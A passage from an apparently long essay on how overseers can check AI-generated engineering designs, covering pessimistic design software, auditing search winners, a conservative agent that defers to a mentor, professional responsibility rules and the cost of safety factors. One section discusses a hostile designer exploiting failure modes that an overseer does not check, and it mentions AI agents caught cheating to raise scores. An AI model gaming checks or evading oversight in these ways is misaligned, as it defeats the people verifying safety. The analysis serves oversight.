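The overseer could instead train several models on the test records and use the disagreement between their predictions to measure the distance. That works for shapes with no single thickness to measure. But if every test in the records was a slow, steady pull, the models may all agree that the resonant bracket is strong. Engineers who compare load paths and stresses, as the FAA asks manufacturers to do, can notice things that no formula includes, but their check requires an expert and takes more than a few minutes.

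### Software that underrates unfamiliar designs

An overseer could also require design software to be cautious about unfamiliar shapes while it searches. Machine-learning researchers have developed ways to do this for offline optimization, in which software looks for a better design using only records of past experiments. Offline optimization usually involves training a model on these records to predict performance, then changing a design in small steps, each in the direction that raises the prediction fastest. This search soon leaves the tested region and ends at designs whose performance the model overestimates.

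Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the model to underrate those designs instead. During training, their procedure starts from tested designs and takes 50 steps uphill on the current model, which leads to designs that a search would probably choose. It then pushes the predictions for those designs down and the predictions for tested designs up. The training minimises

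½ × (average squared error on tested designs) + α × (average prediction for designs the search finds − average prediction for tested designs)

The number α controls how pessimistic the model is. If α is too small, the model still overrates unfamiliar designs, and if it is too large, the search never leaves the tested ones. The final search starts from the best tested design and also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where the training lowered the predictions.

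Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the average prediction for the designs the search finds is no higher than their average true value. The model can still overrate a particular design, because the guarantee covers only the average. The proof also assumes a limit on how sharply true performance can change from one design to the next, and it relies on a simplified theory of neural networks. Resonance fits the first assumption badly, since changing a bracket's thickness by a millimetre or so can turn a safe design into a useless one.

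They tested the method on seven tasks, including the design of superconducting materials, robot bodies, a robot controller, proteins and DNA sequences. It was among the best methods on four, and its average normalised score was 0.985, against 0.852 for the next best. On a task to design a four-legged robot's body, the best design in the records scored 0.565, but plain search on an ordinary model ended at 0.293. On one DNA task the conservative model scored lower than the ordinary one, 0.945 against 0.977, though the results varied by about that much from run to run.

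These scores overstate how well the method can substitute for testing. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the researchers reported the true score of the best one, which can be identified only by testing all 128. In three of the tasks, the "true" score came from another learned model.

Later methods have the same limit. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) lists half a dozen other ways to stop a model from overrating unfamiliar designs, and *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) notes that research in the field has largely focused on such conservative strategies. But *ROOT* (2025) notes that the small amount of recorded data restricts all of these approaches. Pessimism makes the software discount its predictions far from the data, but it can't supply the missing tests.

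### Checking that the software is pessimistic enough

An official can't tell whether software is pessimistic by measuring a bracket with calipers, so someone has to test the software's predictions. Ma and Zhao show that doing this with randomly chosen brackets takes a very large number of tests. Suppose the software overrates a fraction p of all possible brackets by more than some tolerance. If it compares N candidates, the chance that its winner is one of the overrated brackets can be as high as N × p, because the search favors those brackets. To keep that chance below 1% for a search of 1,000 candidates, p has to be below 1 in 100,000. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 tests, none of which could turn up an overrated bracket.

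An overseer who tests only the winners needs far fewer tests. The overseer repeats the whole search on fresh sets of candidates and tests the winner each time. About 300 good results in a row show, with the same confidence, that fewer than 1% of winners fall short, and 29 in a row show that fewer than 10% do. Ma and Zhao prove that no other kind of audit can give this guarantee with substantially fewer tests in the worst case. The guarantee no longer holds if anyone retrains the model or uses it for a different kind of design.

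Ma and Zhao's experiments support auditing the winners instead of relying on average accuracy. Across 432 trained models, the audit's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with their performance in a search at the recommended 120 rounds. For R², the usual measure of accuracy, the correlation fell as low as 0.33. The tasks were choosing settings and architectures for machine-learning models, where Ma and Zhao already knew every true answer, so the evidence for physical structures is indirect.

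A firm can afford thirty tests if it will use the same software for thousands of brackets, but not if it needs only one. In that case, it is easier to load the bracket itself in a laboratory.

### An agent that respects precedent

A system that designs, orders and installs brackets for years can cause harm that a strength score doesn't measure. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that probably never causes an unprecedented kind of disaster, even one its makers can't describe.

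The agent has a list of world-models, each a complete account of how the world responds to its actions, and assigns a degree of belief to each. At every step it takes the models it believes most, until together they cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case reward across those models. Cohen and Hutter call this share β, but it is written b here to avoid confusion with the reliability index. A higher b makes the agent consider less likely models and act more cautiously.

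Such an agent would seldom try anything new, so it also has a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe, that can act in its place. The agent hands over control at random, and does so more often when its beliefs suggest that the mentor would earn much more reward than its own cautious plan. It always hands over control if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened, such as a bracket's collapse from resonance. The proof imagines a "trap" world that is identical to the real one until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Until then both worlds produce the same observations, so no evidence can make the agent favour the real one over the trap. If b is high enough, the trap world stays among the models the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst case of zero, and the agent chooses something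 else or asks the mentor. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause E, without the mentor, is at most

(1 − b) ÷ w_E

where w_E is the agent's initial belief in the trap world. If w_E is one in a million, keeping this chance below 1% takes a b of 99.999999%. Letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start can help, because the agent's belief in both the real world and the trap world grows as it rules out others.

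The theorem assumes that the agent's list includes the true world, that E is simple enough to compute that the list also includes the trap world, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. They give no bound on how long either takes.

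The word "unprecedented" covers good events as well as bad ones. Submitting the first lattice bracket would also be unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave it to the mentor. For novel designs, a very high b is thus close to the scope rule, except that the mentor's past work sets the limits instead of the code. The agent can still outperform the mentor within those limits. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the agent learns to pick the better one more often.

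The guarantee is also limited by what the mentor knows. An engineer who doesn't know about flutter may approve a bridge deck that flutters, as the respected designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did. The guarantee doesn't cover this, because the mentor caused the event, and afterwards it no longer rules out the agent doing the same.

Raising b works much like raising a safety factor, but the difficulties are larger. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is practical to compute only for very simple sets of world-models. Current design software doesn't keep an explicit list of possible worlds with a belief in each, so nobody can set its b. Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Other cautious agents need approximate probabilities for every outcome, and Cohen and Hutter object that learning these would mean observing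 every failure the agent is supposed to avoid, which is also the difficulty for an engineer who needs V_R for a new shape.

### Designers that err, search or intend harm

How well each rule works depends on why a design might be dangerous. Some designers make honest mistakes unrelated to the check. Others mean no harm but optimize hard against the check and end up with designs it wrongly passes. Still others want the structure to fail and know what the overseer will look at.

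| Rule | Designer that errs | Designer that searches | Designer that intends harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only designs within a code | Works for typical structures | Weaker, as the search favours members with the least reserve | Fails if the code omits a failure mode |
| Larger uniform factor | Works if errors are smaller than the reserve | Works if errors are random and the overseer knows their size | Fails |
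| Factor that grows with distance | Works if the distance includes what matters | Fails for properties that the distance leaves out | Fails |
| Pessimistic design software | Helps near tested designs | Helps near tested designs, if someone audits the winners | Works only if the overseer controls the software |

p_u means something different when the designer intends harm. An honest designer hits an unchecked failure mode only by bad luck, but a hostile one can choose it, so p_u is close to 1 whenever it can produce one. It could choose a plate thickness that makes the plate resonate with the pump, or add a shallow notch beside the weld. The notch barely changes the distance from tested designs and hardly weakens a ductile bracket under a single steady load, but it can start a fatigue crack. Raising the safety factor from 1.5 to 3 may delay the failure without preventing it.

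Pessimistic software gives no protection if the hostile designer wrote it or can ignore its predictions. Cohen and Hutter's theorem applies to an agent that follows their procedure, so an overseer would have to confirm that a real system does so.

Real tests hold up better against an adversary. Ma and Zhao prove that if every conclusion rests on true measurements, no model can corrupt it, even one built by an adversary who knows all the right answers. The adversary can only waste tests. But the theorem covers only the quantity that the test measures. If the overseer loads the bracket to 15 kN, the result doesn't show how the bracket handles vibration, and a hostile designer will make sure that it passes at 15 kN.

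An overseer can also limit the designer's choices. If the software may only pick from a catalogue of 200 brackets, engineers can test each one for strength, fatigue and vibration at every pump speed in use. This strict form of the scope rule is the most likely to hold up against a hostile designer, because the overseer has examined every possible choice, but it rules out new shapes. For anything outside the catalogue, the overseer can choose some tests that the designer can't predict and rely on containment, such as a chain under the pump sized by someone other than the designer.

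For structures, the hostile designer is mostly hypothetical. The agents that Cole and colleagues caught cheating were trying to get a higher score, not to produce a dangerous object. The designer that searches hard already exists, and two of the rules depend on the size of its errors and the properties that matter, which the overseer may not know.

### Who signs for the design

Professional bodies have mostly responded to AI by restating who is responsible, not by asking for extra strength. In July 2024, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted *Policy Statement 573*, under which the civil engineer must keep responsibility for design and public safety because AI "cannot be held accountable". ASCE (2025) later warned that overreliance on AI may tempt engineers to work beyond their competence.

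The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applied similar principles to a case in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025). An environmental engineer used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to produce plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure and gave them only a cursory review. The client found that some dimensions were misaligned and that the plans lacked safety features required by local regulations. The society's ethics board did not consider the tool itself unethical, but it concluded that the engineer had failed to keep "responsible charge" of the work before sealing it.

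NSPE's *Responsible Charge* requires the engineer in responsible charge to take an active part from conception to completion, and NSPE says that reviewing finished drawings is not enough. An engineer who sets the loads and constraints, questions the software's choices and understands the result could probably meet this requirement, but one who receives the winning bracket from a search through a million, without knowing why it won, probably could not.

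Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026) takes the same position for the many European countries where engineers have the authority to certify work. Signing is a personal responsibility that engineers can't delegate to tools, and they should approve only what they understand and can justify. For uses that influence design decisions or safety-critical parts, the federation calls for formal verification and validation, traceable assumptions and independent review. It is in effect asking for evidence instead of extra margin, and meeting these requirements would slow down an AI that designs a thousand brackets a day.

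The reviewer also has to be able to find the mistake. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* suggests that a senior engineer review AI-generated designs. It warns, however, that firms may deskill younger engineers by giving AI the work that graduates used to do, which would eventually leave fewer senior engineers able to review designs. It also raises the question of whether a firm that uses AI meets the requirement in many jurisdictions that "competent persons" carry out design. Software that designs to the current Eurocodes may have to be retired when the second generation takes effect, so even the scope rule needs someone to keep the tools up to date.

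A rule for AI-generated designs also depends on disclosure, because you can't tell from a finished bracket who or what chose its shape. NSPE found no universal guideline that requires engineers to disclose their use of AI. Its ethics board concluded that they need not tell the client unless the contract requires it, though it favoured openness when AI plays a large part. If AI designs needed a larger safety factor, an engineer could redraw the software's bracket by hand and use 1.5 instead. Rules based on a code's scope or on how far a design departs from tested ones avoid this problem if they apply to everyone.

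Aviation regulators have concentrated on AI that operates in aviation. EASA's first consultation on AI rules, opened in November 2025, covers AI-based assistance and teamwork between people and AI, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* deals with systems that learn their behaviour and so lack the engineering principles that guide ordinary design. In slides about the roadmap, the FAA (2024) described AI as "an engineering tool, not an intelligent being" and said applicants must demonstrate compliance. Rule 25.307, which limits when analysis can replace tests on large airplanes, applies in the same way whether a person or an AI designed the structure.

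The FAA may also start using AI to review designs. Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, reports that the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, named certification projects among its possible uses for AI. AI could help officials get through 300 pages of analysis, but it would add little protection if their software had learned from the same records as the designer's, because both could overrate the same bracket. Ma and Zhao construct an extreme case in which a procedure that counts a model's own predictions as measurements is certain to approve the wrong design without running any tests.

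## What conservatism costs in weight, performance and money

An overseer who demands a safety factor of 3 instead of 1.5 for an AI-generated pump bracket adds about a kilogram of steel, which the pump's owner will hardly notice. Applying the same factor to a whole rocket could reduce its payload by two-fifths. Engineers best understand the penalties of conservatism for rocket walls and pressure vessels, because they have spent decades trying to lower the old safety factors for both.

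### Thin cylinders

Much of a rocket consists of thin-walled cylinders, which tend to buckle at stresses well below the metal's breaking stress. The theoretical buckling stress of a perfect cylinder is 0.605 × E × t/r, where E is the stiffness of the metal, t the wall thickness and r the radius. Real cylinders buckle at lower loads, mainly because their walls are slightly out of shape.

NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020) is the current edition of a 1965 guide that engineers call SP-8007. It corrects the theory with a "knockdown factor" γ, the share of the theoretical load that a designer may count on:

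γ = 1 − 0.901 × (1 − e^(−φ)), with φ = √(r/t) ÷ 16

For an aluminium cylinder 5 m across with a wall 5 mm thick, r/t is 500, φ is 1.40 and γ is 0.32. In theory the cylinder can carry 6.65 meganewtons (MN), the weight of nearly 680 tonnes, but the designer may count on only 2.14 MN. The ordinary safety factor also applies, so with NASA's factor of 1.4 the theoretical strength has to be 4.4 times the limit load.

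The formula is a lower bound to most of about 200 compression tests that researchers ran between 1928 and 1960. Until about 1950 they did not recognise how much small defects in shape matter, so the quality of the specimens probably varied widely. In high-precision tests, cylinders often reach 70 to 90% of the theoretical load. But the formula has no term for workmanship, so it gives 32% even for a well-made cylinder.

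If tests justified γ = 0.65 for this cylinder, the wall could be thinner. The buckling load is proportional to γ × t², so the wall would need only √(0.32 ÷ 0.65) = 0.70 times the thickness, or 3.5 mm. Each metre of the cylinder would then weigh about 149 kg instead of 212 kg.

Many rocket cylinders have ribs, which make them less sensitive to defects in shape. Hilburger explains in *Developing the Next Generation Shell Buckling Design Factors and Technologies* that two NASA publications from the late 1960s relied on different tests and so recommended different knockdown factors for these cylinders, 0.75 and 0.65. Most designers chose 0.65. Hilburger, who led NASA's later research on the subject, distrusts two of the test series behind that number because their reports leave odd results unexplained. No cylinder buckled below 0.86 of its predicted load in the other series behind it that he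 tabulates. Some ribbed cylinders in the tests behind the 0.75 figure buckled at 0.70, so 0.86 would not be a safe factor, but designers still added metal for decades partly because of two doubtful sets of tests.

### NASA's new factors

NASA set up the Shell Buckling Knockdown Factor Project in 2007 to replace the existing knockdown factors. Its engineers model a cylinder in detail on a computer, then crush a real one to check the model. *NASA's successful 'can crush' will aid heavy-lift rocket design* (2011) describes one such test in Alabama, on a large rocket section. According to NASA, tests of eight subscale and two full-scale metal cylinders led to new factors, which saved mass and money on the core stage of its Space Launch System rocket.

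To find a factor, the engineers push sideways on the simulated wall until it dimples, hold the push constant, and then compress the cylinder. As the push gets harder, the buckling load falls and then levels off, and they take that level as a lower bound. They also work out separate reductions for uneven loading, welds and other features, so that a designer can add or remove each one as the design develops. Under the old method, a designer often kept the original factor even after putting the welds and openings into the computer model, and so counted their effect twice.

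The old factor also covered effects that nobody had listed, and Hilburger acknowledges that a less conservative factor could make designs less robust against them. Welds are one example. *Test and Analysis Correlation of a Large-Scale, Orthogrid-Stiffened Metallic Cylinder* reports that the abrupt change in stiffness along a weld can significantly reduce a cylinder's buckling load. The project therefore studied other kinds of failure alongside the new factors.

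Schultz, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how conservatism affects the mass of sandwich shells, which have two composite skins around a light core. He optimised several structures for both strength and buckling, using knockdown factors from 0.6 to 0.9. Across that range, the mass per square metre varied by 6.1% to 19.6%, depending on the structure. He estimates that better factors could reduce the mass of many such walls by 4 to 19%. The saving is probably small where material strength, rather than buckling, determines most of the thickness.

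Conservatism can also delay launches. Engineers modeled the Space Shuttle's solid rocket booster casings using their measured shape and checked the results against a full-scale buckling test. The casings were lighter than the old factor would have allowed. The analysis also let the Shuttle stand on the pad in stronger winds, which made delays less likely (NASA).

But removing conservatism safely takes a long time. The project was still crushing composite cylinders in December 2019, and *Buckling Test and Analysis of the 8-foot-diameter Sandwich Composite Cylinder Test Article* (Song, Schultz and colleagues, 2022) reported the results of one of those tests two years later. SP-8007 now accepts verification by analysis alone only if tests have validated the model, with a goal of agreement within 10%.

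### Lost payload

Extra structure reduces the speed a rocket can gain because the rocket has to accelerate that mass too. The speed a stage gains equals its exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the rocket's mass before the burn to its mass after.

A two-stage rocket with a payload of 15 tonnes might have a first stage that weighs 25 tonnes empty and carries 400 tonnes of propellant, and a second that weighs 8 tonnes empty and carries 100. With exhaust speeds of 3.0 and 3.4 km/s, the stages add 3.93 and 5.70 km/s. The total of 9.63 km/s is about what it takes to reach a low orbit, including losses to gravity and air resistance.

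An extra tonne on the second stage reduces the payload by a tonne, because the stage and the payload both travel all the way to orbit. An extra tonne on the first stage reduces it by only about 0.11 tonnes, because the rocket drops that stage early. Suppose half of each stage's empty weight is in parts that get heavier in proportion to the safety factor.

| Safety factor | Empty weight of both stages | Payload |
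|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 33 t | 15.0 t |
| 2.0 | 40 t | 12.7 t |
| 3.0 | 52 t | 9.0 t |

A safety factor of 2.0, which the European standard requires for metal parts verified by analysis alone, would reduce this rocket's payload by 15%. To carry 15 tonnes with a factor of 3, the whole rocket would have to be about two-thirds larger, and its launch weight would rise from 548 to about 940 tonnes. The heavier structure needs more propellant, and the larger tanks that hold it must meet the same factor.

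The table overstates the extra weight for walls sized to resist buckling, since their thickness rises only with the square root of the safety factor. Parts that carry their own weight gain more than the table shows, because the added material also increases the load.

Weight compounds on an aircraft too. Suppose an airplane weighs 100 tonnes at take-off, of which 20 tonnes are payload and 80 tonnes are structure, engines and fuel. If a tonne of structure is added and the airplane must keep its payload and range, the wings, engines and fuel must grow as well. If structure, engines and fuel, not counting the added tonne, stay at 80% of the total, the take-off weight rises by five tonnes, to 21 ÷ 0.20 = 105 tonnes.

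### Pressure vessels

The ASME code limits the stress in a pressure vessel's wall to the steel's breaking strength divided by a safety factor, or to two-thirds of its yield strength if that is lower. By engineers' accounts, the factor was 5 before the Second World War, 4 during the war to save steel, 5 again afterwards, and 4 from around 1950. The Hendrix Group Reporter's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000) dates the next cut, to 3.5, to the code's 1999 addenda. The factor was cut because steelmaking, welding, inspection and the understanding of fracture had improved over half a century.

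Division 2, a parallel set of rules, permits higher stresses but has stricter requirements for materials, design and inspection (ASME 2023). Its safety factor was 3.0 in the 1992 edition and 2.4 in the 2015 edition.

The table applies these factors to the vessel from the joint efficiency example, with a radius of 1,000 mm, a pressure of 2 MPa and a fully X-rayed seam. Its steel breaks at 483 MPa and yields at 262 MPa.

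| Factor on breaking strength | Allowable stress | Wall thickness | Steel per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97 MPa | 21.0 mm | 1,045 kg |
| 4 | 121 MPa | 16.7 mm | 832 kg |
| 3.5 | 138 MPa | 14.6 mm | 726 kg |
| 3.0 (Division 2) | 161 MPa | 12.5 mm | 621 kg |
| 2.4 (Division 2) | 175 MPa | 11.5 mm | 572 kg |

Reducing the safety factor from 4 to 3.5 saved 13% of the steel. In the last row, a factor of 2.4 would allow a stress of 201 MPa, but the limit of two-thirds of yield is 175 MPa, so the actual factor on breaking strength is about 2.8.

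Whether the saving justifies Division 2's stricter requirements depends on the prices of steel and inspection. Some companies reserve Division 2 for walls more than 3 or 4 inches thick, but *Economic advantages of Division 2 design for vessels per ASME Code* treats the choice purely as a matter of cost, even for a wall three-quarters of an inch thick.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2017) compared the 1992 and 2015 editions for the US pipeline regulator and judged them equally safe. One reason is that the limit on yield keeps a factor of at least 1.5 against the wall stretching out of shape. The other is that the newer code, which allows thinner walls, has stricter requirements for toughness, the steel's resistance to a growing crack. The longest crack that a wall can tolerate is inversely proportional to the square of the stress. Cutting the safety factor from 4 to 3.5 raises the stress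 by 14%, which shortens that crack by 23% unless the steel is 14% tougher.

Researchers had considered larger reductions in the safety factor. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) reviewed burst tests and failure data. Proposals that drew on its results included several safety factors for Division 2, as low as 1.8, each with its own requirements for design and construction.

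Accident figures from 1998 to 2001 can't show whether the 1999 cut made vessels less safe, because vessels last for decades and very few of those involved can have had the thinner walls. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors counted 2,011 incidents in 1998 and 2,163 in 1999 (ACHR News). The count rose to 2,686 in 2000 (Bulk Transporter, *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase*), then fell to 2,219 in 2001 (Engineered Systems).

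The Board also blamed human error for 86% of the 2001 incidents, a category that included faulty design and fabrication as well as operators' mistakes and poor maintenance. Only one death in 2000 was attributed to faulty design or fabrication. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition of the ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) provides slightly better evidence, since it shows that the factor was still 3.5 more than two decades after the cut. A committee that had seen a run of burst vessels would probably have raised it again.

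### Designs that the rules exclude

An overseer who accepts only designs within a code's scope rejects every better design that the code doesn't cover. Nobody seems to have measured this loss, which would be hard to measure because a design that nobody builds leaves no record of its weight or performance.

The nearest evidence comes from rocket cylinders with triangular ribs (isogrid), which resist buckling partly because they are stiff in twisting. One of the SP-8007 formulas converts a complex wall into an equivalent thickness but leaves out twisting stiffness, so Hilburger warns that it may penalise isogrid. NASA intended the formula for walls without ribs, but designers often use it for ribbed ones, presumably because it gives the lowest answer. For typical ribbed cylinders in compression, it gives a knockdown factor between 0.52 and 0.68. A wall designed with a factor of 0.52 has to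 be 12% heavier than one designed with 0.65, if all its dimensions are scaled up equally.

Codes can also base their rules for newer designs on very little evidence. The SP-8007 rule for unribbed cylinders with layered walls is based on tests of only twelve cylinders, nine of them glass fibre. The older editions had no suitable recommendations for other modern structures, such as composite sandwich cylinders, so designers had to extrapolate (NASA).

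Whether an AI-generated bracket stays lighter under a higher safety factor depends on how much weight its shape saves. Suppose software finds a lattice that is 40% lighter than a plate bracket when both have a safety factor of 1.5, and that the lattice's weight rises in proportion to its factor. The lattice would weigh as much as the plate at a factor of 1.5 ÷ 0.6 = 2.5. A uniform factor of 3 for AI designs would make it 20% heavier than the human-designed plate, which would still have a factor of 1.5.

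The factor that grows with distance from tested designs gives a similar result. In the previous section's example, a bracket three units from the nearest tested one needs a factor of 2.4, which leaves the lattice only 4% lighter than the plate. At five units the factor is 4.1 and the lattice is 64% heavier. For the most unusual shapes, this rule has much the same effect as a ban, so an overseer who wants to benefit from AI search needs a way to test what it produces.

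### When a test is the cheaper choice

Some makers can now test new designs quickly. LEAP 71, a Dubai-based engineering company, generates rocket engines with software called Noyron. TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully tests two different 20kN methalox rocket engines* reports that two of these engines each went from specification to first firing in under three weeks. One has a conventional bell-shaped nozzle, and the other is an aerospike, whose exhaust flows along the outside of a central spike. A partner 3D-printed both from a copper alloy. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that Noyron generated them without direct human design input.

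These are the company's claims, and a first firing shows only that an engine ignites and stays intact during that run, not how many firings it would survive. But if the timing is roughly right, an overseer could ask for a test firing instead of relying on a safety factor. TCT Magazine also reports that the company has hot-fired a new design every 30 days since its first test.

Testing gets slower as engines get bigger. Aspire Space (2026), which plans to use LEAP 71's engines, announced in March that a 200 kN aerospike was complete and would fire later in the year. LEAP 71 hopes to reach that point with a 2,000 kN engine by 2029 (TCT Magazine). Prometheus, an engine from the French space agency CNES and ArianeGroup, is much larger than the 20 kN pair. It was designed between 2015 and 2017 and had its first full firing in June 2023.

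A manufacturer deciding between a test and extra weight can divide the cost of the test by the cost of the extra weight per unit. For example, a $5,000 test that saves 1 kg of steel worth $2 on each bracket pays for itself after 2,500 brackets. If the bracket flies on a rocket's upper stage and each kilogram of payload is worth $5,000, the test pays for itself on the first flight.

The aluminium cylinder falls in between. A 10 m length on an upper stage would be about 630 kg lighter with a knockdown factor of 0.65, which is worth about $3.2 million per flight. A $30 million test programme would pay for itself after ten flights. The prices are invented, and the calculation leaves out the benefit of finding any unchecked failure mode the tests might reveal.

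Testing is less economical when software designs a different bracket for every pump, because each $5,000 test covers one bracket and saves $2 of steel. The manufacturer can add the metal, audit the designs the software selects, or keep to a small catalogue of tested shapes.

No laboratory can put a finished skyscraper through an earthquake, and some other tests would take too long. Hot steel in a boiler tube, for example, slowly stretches under a constant load and can break after years. At such temperatures, the ASME code limits the stress to about two-thirds of the average stress that would break the steel after 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years (Lower and colleagues). Engineers usually estimate that breaking stress by extrapolating from shorter tests. If a new printed alloy has only a year of data, they have to extrapolate much further, and they can allow for the extra uncertainty only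 by making the tube thicker or running it cooler.
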